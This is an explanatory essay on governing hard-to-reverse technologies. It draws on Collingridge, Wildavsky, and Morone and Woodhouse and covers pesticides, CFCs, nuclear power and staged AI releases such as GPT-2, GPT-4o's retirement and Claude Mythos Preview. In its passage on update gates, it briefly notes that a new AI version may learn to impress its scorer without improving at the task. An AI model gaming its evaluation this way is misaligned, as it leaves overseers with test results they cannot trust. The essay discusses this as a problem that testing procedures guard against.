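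These figures are good evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology that is hard to change. They don't address Collingridge's complaint about how much it costs to abandon one. Parson also acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

Parson is less sure about dangerous scientific research. Scientists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. Public funders could insist on these rules because they were paying for much of the work. Nothing terrible happened, but he acknowledges that this may have been luck.

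Control has been less successful when scientists discovered a new way for a technology to cause harm only after it was in wide use, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has also been less successful when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with smartphones and driving. Parson's last group of hard cases is technologies that are difficult to define, including AI. The term "AI" covers many different systems, so a rule aimed at it can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

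### Which parts of AI are hard to change?

Collingridge's four signs give different answers for different parts of AI.

| Sign of inflexibility | Updating a model on the developer's servers | Building a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Hours to restore an old version, months to train a new one | Usually years |
| Large units | One model may serve millions of people, though the developer can update some of them first | Often very large |
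| High capital cost | Low for a small update, high for a new model | High |
| Special infrastructure | Uses servers that already exist | Needs specialised chips, cooling and a large power supply |

By these measures an AI model is much more flexible than a power station. But developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues, and they will want to earn that money back. This spending makes it expensive for the world to use much less AI, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular model, because a data centre can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one.

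Businesses and people who use a model also entrench it. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations. A model can become entrenched even when its developer has complete technical control over it, as happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not restore it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign to save the model that was still going eight months later. In October one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that people could keep using it without the company's help, which would leave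 OpenAI unable to withdraw it again.

Businesses had more time, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API. It switched off the oldest version on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists this version among seventeen model identifiers removed that day, and notes that customers also lost the versions they had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes). Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) explains that companies whose software called these models had to switch to another. The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners to check their plug-ins, some of which may run on the smaller GPT-4o mini, so a business can evidently depend on a model without knowing it.

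This entrenchment is fairly mild, since user attachment delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months but didn't prevent it. How long a model has been in use probably matters, since OpenAI was able to roll back an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when the update was only days old. Users get attached to other models too. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement was worse.

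Alternatively, removing GPT-4o in August 2025 may have been the mistake. In that case, OpenAI discovered it almost at once and corrected it within days, as Collingridge recommended, and could do so because it still had the old model. Under either reading, the company was replacing a product rather than responding to an emergency, so the episode is weak evidence about what it would do if a popular model turned out to be seriously dangerous.

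### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is largely Collingridge's problem from a policymaker's point of view. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting for stronger evidence could even make it impossible to reduce a risk, for instance if AI capabilities improved suddenly.

Collingridge worried about people getting stuck with a bad technology, while Bengio and colleagues also worry about getting stuck with a bad policy. A licensing rule, for example, creates officials, consultants and compliant companies that may resist changing it. Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Knowledge about cars accumulated over decades, but by the time researchers have studied one AI model properly, most people may be using its successor.

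If policies can become entrenched too, it makes sense to want ones that are easy to correct. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their rules. Parson similarly proposed letting regulators of high-stakes technologies in general act on weaker evidence, provided that they could later tighten or loosen the controls, and giving more of these decisions to technical bodies. He admits that this would take some power away from democratic institutions. Companies may also find it hard to plan around rules that keep changing.

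Governments can also try to get the evidence sooner. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. They warn that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Not everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, but if a company asks a government to wait for better evidence, the government can reasonably ask the company to help produce it. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, China, the European Union and the United States have all called for and begun to introduce measures that might do this, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting.

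Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers each risk separately, arguing that developers can't wait for conclusive evidence about severe harms but can defer some other risks until they know more about the relevant capabilities. A worry may turn out to be unfounded, and safeguards are easier to design once people know what they are for. Collingridge's work suggests also asking, before deferring a risk, how much harder it will be to fix later. A later fix is easy if it only takes a software update, but it could be very hard if thousands of businesses would have to rebuild their products first.

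## When does learning from error work?

Making decisions that can be corrected only helps if people notice their mistakes and act on them, which can happen within a season or take decades. Writers have argued since the 1940s that trial and error is usually the best way to handle complicated problems. Their disputes with critics have made it fairly clear when another approach is better.

### Small steps in politics

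Karl Popper, the philosopher Collingridge followed, wanted governments to reform society in small steps, which he called piecemeal social engineering. Reformers would change one institution at a time, compare the results with what they had expected, and watch for side effects. In a passage that Econlib's *Fine tuning policy* quotes, he also warned against any reform so large and complicated that the reformer can't tell causes from effects. Suppose a government raises the tobacco tax, bans cigarette advertising and closes half the tobacco shops in the same month. If smoking falls, the government won't know which measure to keep. According to the philosophy site Dialektika, Popper thought people already ran small social experiments all the time, such as when they introduced a new tax or opened a shop.

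The political economist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, thought that officials could hardly work in any other way. He imagined an official who has to control inflation. In theory, the official would compare every possible policy, even abolishing markets, in the kind of exhaustive calculation that Simon had doubted anyone could do. In practice, he picks one main goal, such as steady prices, keeps a few others in mind and ignores the rest. He compares the present policy with a slightly different one, adopts the change if enough people agree to it, even for different reasons, and then repeats the process. Political scientists call this incrementalism. Lindblom argued that it avoids serious, lasting mistakes because officials can correct a small misstep fairly quickly.

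Small steps can still lead to a bad result. Econlib points out that the American health care system, which many people think has serious flaws, grew out of this kind of piecemeal reform. Some changes also can't be made in steps. When Sweden moved from driving on the left to the right in 1967, everyone had to switch at once.

Cox (2019) argues in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* that Lindblom's method works badly when feedback is sparse, late or incomplete, and that relying on it is too optimistic when a single misstep could ruin the organisation that makes it. Lindblom wrote mainly about ordinary government policy, where such missteps are rare, but they are a bigger concern with dangerous technologies.

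### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error even for nuclear power. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he set out his argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, which he expanded in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He opposed the rule, which he called "trial without error", that nobody should try a new technology without a guarantee against error.

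Wildavsky argued that a society that permits no errors can't learn much, because scientists make progress by discovering that theories are wrong, and voters by removing governments that have failed. A rule against errors would also stop nearly everything new, since nobody knows exactly how a new thing will turn out. He thought the rule would have stopped the steam engine.

Wildavsky thought that running fewer trials would make technology more dangerous in the long run. Early models of a machine are rarely reliable, and the machine becomes safer as people use it and fix its faults. If people run fewer trials, they find fewer of these faults.

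He also thought that complete prevention was too expensive. Possible harms far outnumber actual ones, and anyone who has to prove a product harmless must rule them out one by one. Small companies can't afford this, so they drop out, and everyone comes to rely on a few large organisations with similar products. An unexpected failure then affects everybody at once, when society has already spent the resources it needed for recovery.

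Wildavsky extended the point about resources to whole populations. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, he argued that richer people can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often, so an expensive safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. He concluded that a rule should at least prevent more deaths than it causes. This test is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of how many deaths a given loss of income causes.

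He himself proposed balancing anticipation, which means preventing predicted harms, with resilience, which means being able to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted. He thought society should guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the others as they appear. Like Collingridge, he wanted society to keep several technologies in use, and he said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply.

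Wildavsky never claimed that trial and error suits every danger. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In *Searching for Safety*, he again agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

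This concession makes his position reasonable, but it brings back the problem of foresight. Somebody has to decide in advance which harms are the most dangerous, and the worst one may not be on anyone's list. He also objected that analysts who add extra caution at the end of a risk assessment count the danger twice, because the assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes. That is true if the extra caution is for harms they have already assessed, but not if it is an allowance for harms they haven't thought of.

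### Making errors survivable

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research, ozone depletion and global warming. They had assumed regulators had botched the job, and were surprised by how sensible many of the regulators' methods were. Both had worked for Lindblom, and Wildavsky encouraged them when their project was in trouble.

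In Morone and Woodhouse's view, ordinary trial and error works well when people can bear the consequences of an error and get understandable feedback fairly soon. When a technology doesn't meet these conditions, planners can't simply rely on analysis instead, tempting as that is, because a full analysis requires knowledge that nobody has yet. Morone and Woodhouse recommended changing the situation until trial and error becomes possible.

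When conditions are poor for learning from error, the remedy depends on the problem. If an error could be severe, people can start with precautions that are stricter than seems necessary while they know little. They can also test the worst cases instead of waiting for an accident, and rank the dangers if there are too many to study them all. If they can't tell what caused a result, they can run a pilot programme that controls the other influences. If feedback would come too late, they can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium for the atomic bomb. As they learn more, they tighten or relax the precautions.

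Woodhouse and Collingridge later called this approach intelligent trial and error, meaning trial and error arranged in advance so that errors are small, quickly noticed and correctable. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators were worst at the arranging in advance. Regulators usually waited for errors to emerge, when they could have set up a system beforehand to spot them and respond.

They chose technologies that had not caused a catastrophe in the United States, so their evidence can't show how often similar precautions have failed elsewhere. Their study excludes the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. They acknowledge that luck, and harms that hadn't yet appeared, may explain part of the American record.

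### A checklist

Pesticides illustrate these conditions well because farmers have been making mistakes with them, and correcting some, for about 150 years. The two general conditions can be divided into six specific ones. The examples come from Morone and Woodhouse.

| Condition | Where pesticides met it | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The error is small | Each badly timed spraying harmed local bees | DDT and related chemicals killed more than a million fish in some single incidents |
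| People can see it | Beekeepers noticed the losses | Arsenic built up in orchard soil until new trees would hardly grow |
| It appears promptly | Houseflies in Sweden resisted DDT within two years | Persuasive evidence of DDT's harmful effects took about 25 years |
| People can trace its cause | Researchers put a net around a tree and its bees, sprayed it, and saw many of the bees die | Newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues for an outbreak of illness around Philadelphia in 1925 |
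| People can reverse it | Farmers could wait to spray until the blossom was over | Arsenic remained in some Mississippi Valley rice fields decades later |
| Someone has the motive and power to correct it | Fruit growers needed bees to pollinate their trees | American growers did little about arsenic on fruit until Britain threatened to stop buying it |

A technology doesn't have to do well on every condition. People can tolerate slow discovery of an error if the harm is small and reversible, and a fairly large error if they can stop it at once. But the last condition, that people act on the errors they find, has no good substitute, because knowing about an error doesn't correct it.

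In 1919, for example, health officials in Boston began seizing apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the accepted level of arsenic. The US Department of Agriculture tried for about a decade to educate growers, with little success. Then, in late 1925, British newspapers began campaigning against American fruit, and the British government threatened a complete embargo. Exporters soon cut the arsenic on fruit bound for Britain, although nobody had learned anything new about arsenic in the meantime. Fruit for Americans improved more slowly and stayed above the British limits, because farmers had strong support in Congress.

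### Genetic research after Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common human gut bacterium. Some colleagues feared that a laboratory worker might become infected and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974 a committee of scientists asked researchers to put off the riskiest experiments, and they did. An international conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety rules in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

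The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment and set conditions for the rest according to their possible danger. The riskiest permitted work required a laboratory with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air. Researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody could have recalled a dangerous organism once it had spread, so these measures aimed to keep any escape small.

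Researchers then tested for the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, and the bacteria all died within a few days. Over two years, researchers checked the stools of 64 people who worked with the bacteria and never found any. To test a worst case, they put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made the mice ill, and it did so less often than the virus itself would have.

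The evidence had gaps. Critics pointed out that the one harmful combination created a new route to infection, and that some strains of the bacterium can settle in people taking antibiotics. But most experts found the results reassuring. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment.

Parson wondered whether the good outcome was luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the standard laboratory bacteria, because researchers had tried to produce the harm in tests and mostly failed. The case is weaker on the last line of the checklist. The scientists who judged the risks wanted to do the research, and the NIH both funded and regulated it. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American nuclear regulator of the time, also had both roles, and experts still argued fiercely about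 reactors. Even so, the people in charge had much more to gain from relaxing the rules than from tightening them, and they never faced evidence that required them to tighten the rules.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) met almost none of the conditions. Manufacturers had used them in refrigerators since the 1930s because they don't burn and, unlike ammonia, aren't toxic. They later used them in spray cans too. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that the gases were drifting up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart. This would release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 2% more skin cancer.

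Waiting for damage to show was not a workable way to test whether CFCs destroy ozone. The gases could take ten years to reach the stratosphere. Ozone levels also vary naturally by as much as 25% from day to day, so most scientists thought they couldn't recognise a loss until about 5% of the ozone had gone. By then a quick correction would be impossible, because CFCs can last for a century.

Scientists tested parts of the theory separately. Using weather balloons, they found that the gases reached the stratosphere in the expected amounts and disappeared at the expected heights. Laboratory experiments confirmed that ultraviolet light released the chlorine. The American Chemical Society, a professional body, objected that any restriction on CFCs would be the first regulation to depend entirely on an unverified prediction. The United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but it allowed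 CFCs in refrigerators because manufacturers argued that there were no economical substitutes. Sweden, Canada, Denmark and Norway also banned the sprays, but most European countries did not.

The estimates then became less alarming. In 1979 a National Research Council panel expected CFCs and similar chemicals to destroy about 16.5% of the world's ozone eventually. By 1983 the council's figure was between 2% and 4%. A regulator who followed the latest estimate would have had good reason to relax. But new calculations in 1984 and 1985 suggested that if use kept growing, losses could accelerate and reach about 15%. In 1985 British scientists also reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which the models had not predicted. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only in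 the 2060s.

Regulators had to rely on theory rather than experience, and the theory was right about how CFCs destroy ozone but unreliable about how much would be lost. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was a sensible response, because spray cans were a large and fairly dispensable use, and banning it gained time with little disruption. However, governments that had taken this easy step were slow to take the next one, and by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much of these chemicals as it had at the height of the controversy.

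### Nuclear power

American nuclear engineers began cautiously. In the late 1940s a safety committee ruled that a planned test reactor was too large to be built just outside Chicago, so the Atomic Energy Commission moved it to a desert site about 40 miles from Idaho Falls, then a city of 20,000. Later power stations were built closer to towns, but each had a containment building designed to hold in radioactive material after the worst accident the designers considered credible, which made mistakes inside the reactor tolerable.

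Then the reactors grew very quickly. In the early 1960s the largest one in operation produced 200 megawatts. In 1963 power companies ordered three that were two to three times as powerful as that. In 1965 they ordered seven that were three to five times as powerful, and in 1966 they ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. None of the reactors ordered in 1963 had started up by then, so the companies had committed to the largest size before they had any experience with the sizes in between.

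Containment also became a weaker safeguard as reactors grew, because engineers could no longer guarantee that it would hold if the core of a large reactor melted. The AEC responded in 1967 by putting more effort into preventing meltdowns, which meant predicting all the ways one might start. Regulators always had another possibility to consider, and they kept ordering design changes, even to reactors that were already running. These changes contributed to a rise in the labour needed to build a plant. In 1974 the AEC estimated that plants due to open in the early 1980s would take 8.5 hours per kilowatt, compared with 3.5 for those of the early 1970s.

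Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and assumed that a reactor that could survive those could survive smaller faults. In the accident, a stuck valve and the operators' response to it were enough to damage the core. The operators took more than two hours to realise that the valve was open. But the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the core, and the average dose to people within 50 miles was less than 1% of their annual dose from natural sources.

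So the reactor withstood several mistakes at once, and regulators learned from the accident to take operator errors and minor faults more seriously. But dozens of large reactors were already operating, which made the lesson expensive to apply. With smaller steps in the 1960s, regulators would probably have learned some of these lessons earlier. Smaller steps would also have meant burning more coal in the meantime, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

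### How often are the alarms false?

Wildavsky worried most about restrictions on things that turn out to be harmless. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor are mainly about the opposite mistake, failing to act on early warnings of real hazards. For the first volume, the editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

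In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked more systematically. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had restricted something because they suspected a risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases where a restriction had reduced one risk and increased another.

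Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their result is awkward for the critics, since many of the 88 cases came from the critics' own books. But the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the unsettled cases, which make up a third of the 88, or about 29. If all the unsettled risks are real, there were four false alarms among roughly 62 cases, or 6%. If none of them is real, there were 33 false alarms, or just over half. Neither figure gives the error rate of precautionary rules in general, because nobody has counted the rules that critics never complained about.

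Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the cases that Hansen and his colleagues classed as real in an earlier version of the study. He objects that they treated some uncertain statistical associations as proven causes, and some deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as facts. If he is right, some of the "real" risks should be classed as unsettled.

The definition also leaves out some harmful false alarms. A small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. The link was false, but some parents refused to vaccinate their children because of it. Hansen and Tickner don't count this case because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

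### Precaution has victims too

Hansen and Tickner describe the harm from the four false alarms as mainly economic, except in the case of the 1976 swine flu campaign. The US government vaccinated millions of people against an epidemic that never came, and the campaign caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

Precaution can also kill people by causing delay. A review of *Searching for Safety* from the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, gives the example of exhaustive testing that holds up new medicines. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator asks for two more years of tests. If the drug is sound, 2,000 people die waiting for it. Suppose also that the tests would be certain to find a hidden fault, which would otherwise kill 10,000 more people than the drug saved before doctors traced the cause. The tests then save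 lives on average only if the chance of such a fault is more than one in six. A regulator may still be tempted to ask for them when the chance is much lower, because the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than the victims of a delay.

It helps to decide in advance what evidence would end a precaution. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compares much of modern risk assessment to the European witch hunts, in which no possible observation could prove a suspect innocent. He thought a chemical could be just as impossible to clear, because an investigator who finds no harm can always try a more sensitive test or a different animal. The comparison is harsh, and his figure of half a million executions is about ten times what historians now estimate, but his account of how the hunts declined in Spain is useful. In 1610 the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frías reviewed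 the burnings at Logroño and found no case of witchcraft. He ordered inquisitors to stop using torture and to ignore accusations without independent evidence, and the number of trials fell sharply.

Researchers could specify tests whose results would justify relaxing the NIH rules for genetic research. The Delaney Clause, an American food law, could not be relaxed in this way because it banned any additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the amount or large the benefit. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, they could find a suspect substance in almost every food, and regulators rarely applied the law.

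## How does a developer stage the release of an AI model?

Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators were worst at preparing for errors before any had happened. Most of the work in a staged release is this preparation. The developer chooses what to restrict at first and decides what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. It then releases the model within those limits, monitors it, and widens access, keeps it the same, or withdraws the model.

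### Choosing what to restrict

The number of users is the most familiar thing to restrict, but a developer has several others to choose from.

| What the developer restricts | A cautious first stage | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Publish a small version | Publish larger versions |
| Users | A few chosen companies | Anyone with an account |
| Functions | Text only | Text and images |
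| Permissions | The model suggests a change to a file and a person makes it | The model changes files itself |
| Volume | A few requests an hour | Thousands of requests an hour |

The best restriction depends on the harm the developer fears. A limit of 50 answers an hour would slow a spammer down, but it would hardly hinder someone who needs a single answer about growing a dangerous virus. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest stopping the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs by filtering a model's answers, and slowing the production of misinformation by limiting how often people can use the model.

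OpenAI staged the release of GPT-4 partly by function. It released the model for text in March 2023, but at first only one partner, an app for blind people called Be My Eyes, could use it to interpret images. ChatGPT subscribers got that function in September. The company staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by type of customer. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that only businesses could use it initially. A developer may also restrict a release at a government's request, as happened with GPT-5.6.

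Lifting one restriction at a time makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause, which is also why Popper wanted governments to change one institution at a time. But it is slow, because a developer that watches for two weeks before lifting each of five restrictions needs ten weeks to lift them all. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra. On that timetable, a company would finish releasing one model just as its successor was ready, so it has a strong incentive to lift several restrictions together.

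### Setting the gate

A developer who looks at the test results before deciding what counts as a pass can easily find reasons to pass. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a stricter procedure. It is for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, and in particular for agents that propose changes to themselves. The tester first freezes the new version, so that nobody can tune it to the test, and then gives it and an older version the same fresh set of tasks. If Δ is the average difference between their scores, the new version has to achieve

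Δ ≥ *δ* on at least one main goal, and

Δ ≥ −*ε* on every ability the developer wants to protect,

where *δ* is the smallest improvement worth having and *ε* is the largest loss the developer will tolerate. The developer chooses both numbers before the test. The new version must also respect fixed limits, such as which files it may open, and no gain in score can make up for breaking one.

Lonkar compares the new version's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version instead of the one now in use. Suppose a developer accepts any update that refuses dangerous requests at most one percentage point less often than its predecessor. After ten updates, the refusal rate could fall from 98% to 88% even though every update passed. If every update were compared with the same 98% version, the second update to lower the rate by a point would fail.

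This kind of evidence takes a lot of testing. If each task is scored from 0 to 1, the statistical bound Lonkar uses requires about 2,400 fresh tasks before the tester can be 95% confident that the true difference is no more than 0.05 below the measured one. Lonkar also wants a separate sample to check the scoring, because a new version may have become better at impressing the scorer without improving at the task. So far, Lonkar has tested the procedure in a statistical simulation but not on a real agent.

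Developers of frontier models rarely have exact criteria for moving to the next stage of release. Gipiškis and colleagues describe deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable as arguably the hardest step in releasing a general-purpose model, because it requires moral as well as technical judgement. Engineers in older industries can sometimes look up an agreed limit in a technical standard, but nobody has agreed on such limits for the newest AI. A developer also can't set a pass mark for a misuse it hasn't listed, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

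### Shadow running, canary releases and rollback

Software companies have long had to change products while millions of people are using them. They developed ways to try a new version on real work and limit the damage it can do.

In shadow running, the company sends copies of real requests to the new version, but customers see only the old version's answers. Engineers compare the two sets of answers. A bank could run a new fraud detector this way for a month and count how many legitimate payments it would have blocked. Shadow running needs extra computing power, and it can't show how customers would react to the new answers. It is also awkward for software that takes actions. Customers would pay twice if the shadow copy of a payment system sent its payments, so engineers have to switch off the sending and leave that part untested.

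OpenAI used a related method to forecast the misbehaviour of GPT-6 Astra. It simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and included the forecast in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new version first. The name comes from the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. An engineer might send 1% of traffic to the new version and compare its crashes, delays and complaints with those of a similar group still on the old one. The engineer needs to compare the two groups over the same hours, so that a problem such as a network fault affects both and isn't mistaken for a flaw in the new version. If the new version does no worse, the engineer raises the share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%. Companies often automate the comparison so that the rollout stops when errors rise above a set level.

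If the canary fails, the engineer rolls back to the old version. To make this quick, the company has to keep the old version ready to run and make sure the new one doesn't convert stored data, such as customer records, into a form the old one can't read.

### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike skipped the canary stage for one kind of update, which caused one of the largest computer failures in history on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of attack and runs so deep inside the operating system that a fault in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the small files that describe new methods of attack to all its customers at once, to protect them quickly.

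At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike sent out a file that told its program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. When the program looked for the last one, it read a part of memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files contained an error and passed this one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

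According to CrowdStrike's analysis, it had sent out four updates of the same type since March without trouble. Those successes were misleading because the updates accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But a computer that kept crashing and restarting often couldn't download the correction, so staff spent days repairing many machines by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. It would probably have noticed within minutes, because those machines would have stopped reporting to it. The other 99% would have waited an extra hour for protection against a new method of attack. That delay could matter during a fast-moving attack, but the risk is small compared with the damage the crashes caused. CrowdStrike later introduced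 staged releases for these files too, beginning with a canary group.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

The best-known early staged release in AI is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only the smallest of its four versions, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It published the second-smallest version in May, the third in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

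Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI wanted time between releasing one size of model and the next to study the models and see what each release led to. Outside partners did some of this work. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. The largest model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI counted the small difference between the top two in favour of releasing the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the models to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered this rate too low to rely on alone.

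OpenAI also searched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. The forum search was weaker evidence than the credibility scores, because a competent propagandist has little reason to discuss the work in public.

Many AI researchers objected to the staged release. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check or study a model they didn't have. A developer that holds a model back also gains time only until somebody else builds a similar one. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

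OpenAI also could not undo any step, because it published the weights each time. If the third size had proved harmful, the company could have cancelled the fourth but not withdrawn the third. Releasing the smaller models first therefore gave some protection against dangers that increase with model size, but none against an unexpected danger in a model already published.

In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which it attributed to its earlier expectation of a sudden jump in AI progress. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected that releasing GPT-2 gradually was already consistent with iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given what people knew at the time.

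Brundage seems to be right about the motive. In 2019 OpenAI named spam, impersonation and propaganda as the dangers, and these don't depend on whether general intelligence arrives suddenly. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. No disaster followed, but a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Outside researchers waited up to nine months for the full model, while OpenAI gathered some evidence about a kind of misuse on which there had been almost none. That seems a fair exchange for one model, though less so as a rule for every model.

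### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview first to people who repair software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A draft announcement, which became public by accident in March, warned of a coming wave of models whose attacks would far outpace defenders, according to Fortune (2026). People who repair software also need to find its flaws, so giving them the model first could reduce the danger for everyone else.

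Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it had not released commercially.

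Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

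Verifying, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. Partners and software maintainers had far more flaws than they could quickly handle, so Anthropic planned to shift its help towards repairs. A test of the model alone would probably not have measured this backlog, because its size depends on how many people are available to deal with the model's findings.

Anthropic said it needed safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking legitimate security work before it could release Mythos-level abilities generally. In June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had built them. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without such safeguards. Anthropic could therefore decide when to release these abilities itself, but it could not control how long defenders would have them before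 attackers did.

Choosing partners this way leaves most potential users waiting. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need the strongest tools, but only about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. The others still benefited somewhat, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

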